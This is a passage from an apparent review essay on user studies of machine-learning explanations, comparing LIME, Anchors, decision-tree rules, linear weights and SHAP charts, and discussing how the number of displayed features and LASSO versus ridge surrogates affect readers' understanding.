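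On income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1.0 point and Anchors by only 1.7.

These results don't establish that weights beat rules on tabular data. Each gain has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference between them, about six points, has a margin of about twelve. Hase and Bansal also tested five methods on two kinds of data, which makes ten comparisons. A strict correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.005, and LIME's result doesn't meet that threshold.

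One of their examples shows why a short rule can fail in a counterfactual test. The model gave a positive score to a review that began "A bittersweet film", and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced this word with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and gave the reader no basis for predicting the new score. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, including the three that had changed, but its intercept was 0.91. A reader would therefore have expected the prediction to stay positive, but it became negative.

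Participants also rated LIME higher than Anchors on both kinds of data, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted more accurately with explanations they rated higher. This is a reason to discount studies that only ask people which explanation they like, including the one in which anchors got 21 votes.

### Rules and weights in 2026

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, March 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 340 people recruited online. They saw a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a random alternation of the two, as explanations of a black-box neural network. The network used six attributes to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Each person first predicted the network's output 40 times, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. They then had 40 attempts to reverse a prediction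 by changing one attribute.

| Task | Explanation | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms | visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict, wine | hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Reverse the prediction, wine | both kinds of trial | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Only these comparisons showed a clearly significant difference. People did better with rules on mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree had two fewer leaves than the one for wine, and better with weights on wine, whose attributes had more linear effects. People with rules did much worse once the tree disappeared from the screen, falling from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, whereas people with weights did about as well from memory.

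Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the test cases so that both kinds of surrogate agreed with the neural network 90% of the time. The experiment therefore compares how well people read the two formats when fidelity is equal, although it would normally differ between them.

The surrogates were global, so one tree or one set of weights covered the whole dataset. People could learn it over dozens of trials, which made the weights' advantage when working from memory useful. LIME produces new coefficients for every input, so its readers have little reason to memorise them. The trials with a visible explanation are more relevant to a local explanation that stays on the screen, and the only clear difference in those trials favoured rules.

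The researchers excluded 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, nearly half of everyone who took it. The remaining participants may understand both kinds of explanation better than the general public does.

In interviews with 24 students, some multiplied each weight by the attribute's value and roughly added up the results, ignoring the small ones. Others skipped the arithmetic and only checked whether an attribute was high and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer model of a reader that could use either strategy. On the wine data, which had large numbers, the simulated reader was right 48% of the time with arithmetic and 73% without it. On the mushroom data, arithmetic was better, at 63% against 53%.

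Readers don't need to multiply coefficients by feature values when LIME uses on/off features, because every feature of the original input has the value 1 and its coefficient is already its contribution. They would need to do so for a linear surrogate on raw columns, such as C-LIME, unless the software displayed the products.

### Working through a model by hand

Arithmetic may also explain why trees did so well in an earlier study. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition question and said they had really tried. Each person worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network for one input, then predicted the output after a small change to that input without redoing the whole calculation. Guessing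 would give 50% accuracy on either task.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The tree's lead over logistic regression was far too large to be due to chance. But people with the tree only had to follow a flow chart, while people with the logistic regression had to fill in a worksheet, multiplying numbers such as −218 by 0.2, adding the products and putting the total into an exponential formula. Reading a LIME bar chart requires none of this arithmetic. The inputs were also meaningless letters, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject to check an answer.

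Slack and colleagues tested complete models rather than surrogates, each with two to five inputs. Even with so few inputs, participants were less accurate on trees when the path to the answer was longer. An exact tree for ten additive features would need ten questions on every path, so trees could lose their advantage in the cases that best suit a linear surrogate.

### Using explanations to make a decision

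A loan officer needs to know whether to accept a model's output, but doesn't need to predict it, because the model displays it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, studied this with 288 people, who on average reported little familiarity with approving loans. Each person decided eight loan applications after eight practice ones and earned a bonus for every correct decision.

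Some participants had no help, and others saw only a random forest's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: SHAP values as a bar chart, a rule from Anchors, three similar applicants, or three changes that would reverse the prediction. The researchers expected the bar chart to lead to the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant effect (p = 0.035, above the threshold of 0.01, which was set to account for multiple tests). The rules showed no sign of an effect.

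With about 48 people per group and eight decisions each, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The forest was also wrong on three of the eight applications, far more often than its stated accuracy of 83% suggests. Cau and Spano arranged this to see whether people would follow bad advice.

In written comments, ten people who saw the bar chart wanted to know why the attributes had those weights. Twelve who saw rules found them useful and easy to understand, and another twelve complained that they gave no reasoning. A loan officer can learn from either kind of surrogate what the model responds to, but not whether the model should respond to it.

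Rules may have a disadvantage here. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rules and examples tend to make people rely on a prediction even when it is wrong. A rule with 95% precision sounds authoritative, but precision measures how often the rule agrees with the black-box model, which may be wrong.

### How many features people can use

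The usual argument for a sparse surrogate is that people can only handle a few items at once. Writers often cite George Miller's 1956 estimate of seven items, give or take two, or Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four. Both are estimates of short-term memory capacity, and they don't limit the length of a bar chart because a reader can look back at it. Ribeiro and colleagues used six words in one test and ten in another, and left the best value of K to future work.

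*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of length directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Only half saw the coefficients. The two regressions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

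When the coefficients were visible, people predicted the output of the two-feature model much better than the output of the eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worse than the other groups, including people who saw none. These results support short explanations, but they cover only two lengths, so they don't show where between two and eight features an explanation becomes too long.

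People didn't use the model better when they understood it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model and its coefficients followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. The model overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, and people who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

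Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out unusual combinations of features, and the difference almost disappeared. Adding a warning that the input is unusual might therefore improve a local explanation more than removing another feature.

The 2026 study of rules and weights by Bin Rawshan and colleagues is less favourable to sparsity. Some participants saw a linear model with three non-zero weights and others saw one with six, and complexity had no significant effect. With only about 28 people in each combination of dataset, format and complexity, they could have missed a small effect. Their interviews suggest another explanation, that readers ignore small weights and so shorten a list of six themselves.

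Studies of rules found that length increases the time people take more consistently than it reduces their accuracy. The 2025 survey describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 people, in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. Slack and colleagues summarise six experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 people in total, in which more complicated sets of rules also took longer to use but did not significantly reduce accuracy.

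Cutting a local surrogate from eight features to two also usually makes it fit the black-box model worse. People could then become better at predicting the surrogate but worse at predicting the model. This problem did not arise in the apartment study, because its two-feature model was as accurate as the eight-feature one.

### Exact zeros and hidden features

A program can show five features because LASSO has set the other coefficients to zero, or because the program has fitted a ridge regression to all the features and displays only the five largest coefficients. No published study seems to have tested whether readers respond differently to the two explanations. Both are charts with five bars, so any difference would have to come from the lengths of the bars or from what readers assume about the missing features.

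Those differences can be large. Suppose an image has 30 patches, each present in half the copies. The black-box model starts from a score of 0.10 and adds 0.06 for each of five patches and 0.02 for each of the other 25, so the full image scores 0.90. Ridge with a weak penalty recovers these effects almost exactly. If only its five longest bars are shown, they are correct but add up to 0.30, while the 25 hidden bars add up to 0.50. LASSO with Captum's default penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.04, stopping at zero. It therefore shows five bars of 0.02 and predicts 0.55 for the full image instead of 0.90.

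A reader who wants to know what happens if one of the five patches disappears can get the right answer from the ridge chart, but the LASSO chart shows only a third of the effect. Neither chart shows the effect of the other 25 patches, so the reader may conclude that they don't matter. An extra bar on the ridge chart, labelled "25 other patches: +0.50", could correct this. The LASSO chart has no remainder to show because its surrogate ignores those patches. LIME's Python package could include such a bar for images, since it fits every patch by default and then displays five.

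Among the closest experiments, those on linear models with two or three features compared models containing exact zeros with longer lists that showed every coefficient. They did not test lists with some coefficients hidden. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) asks people to rate pairs of short texts based on SHAP values. One text in each pair uses features selected only for how informative they are, and the other uses features selected partly for how easy they are to understand. The study examines which features a reader should see, and it relies on ratings, which did not predict understanding in Hase and Bansal's tests.

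A simple, direct test would split participants into three groups. The first would see LASSO's coefficients, the second the five largest ridge coefficients, and the third the same ridge chart with a bar for the remaining coefficients. All participants would then predict how removing one listed patch, one unlisted patch, and ten unlisted patches together would change the black-box model's score.
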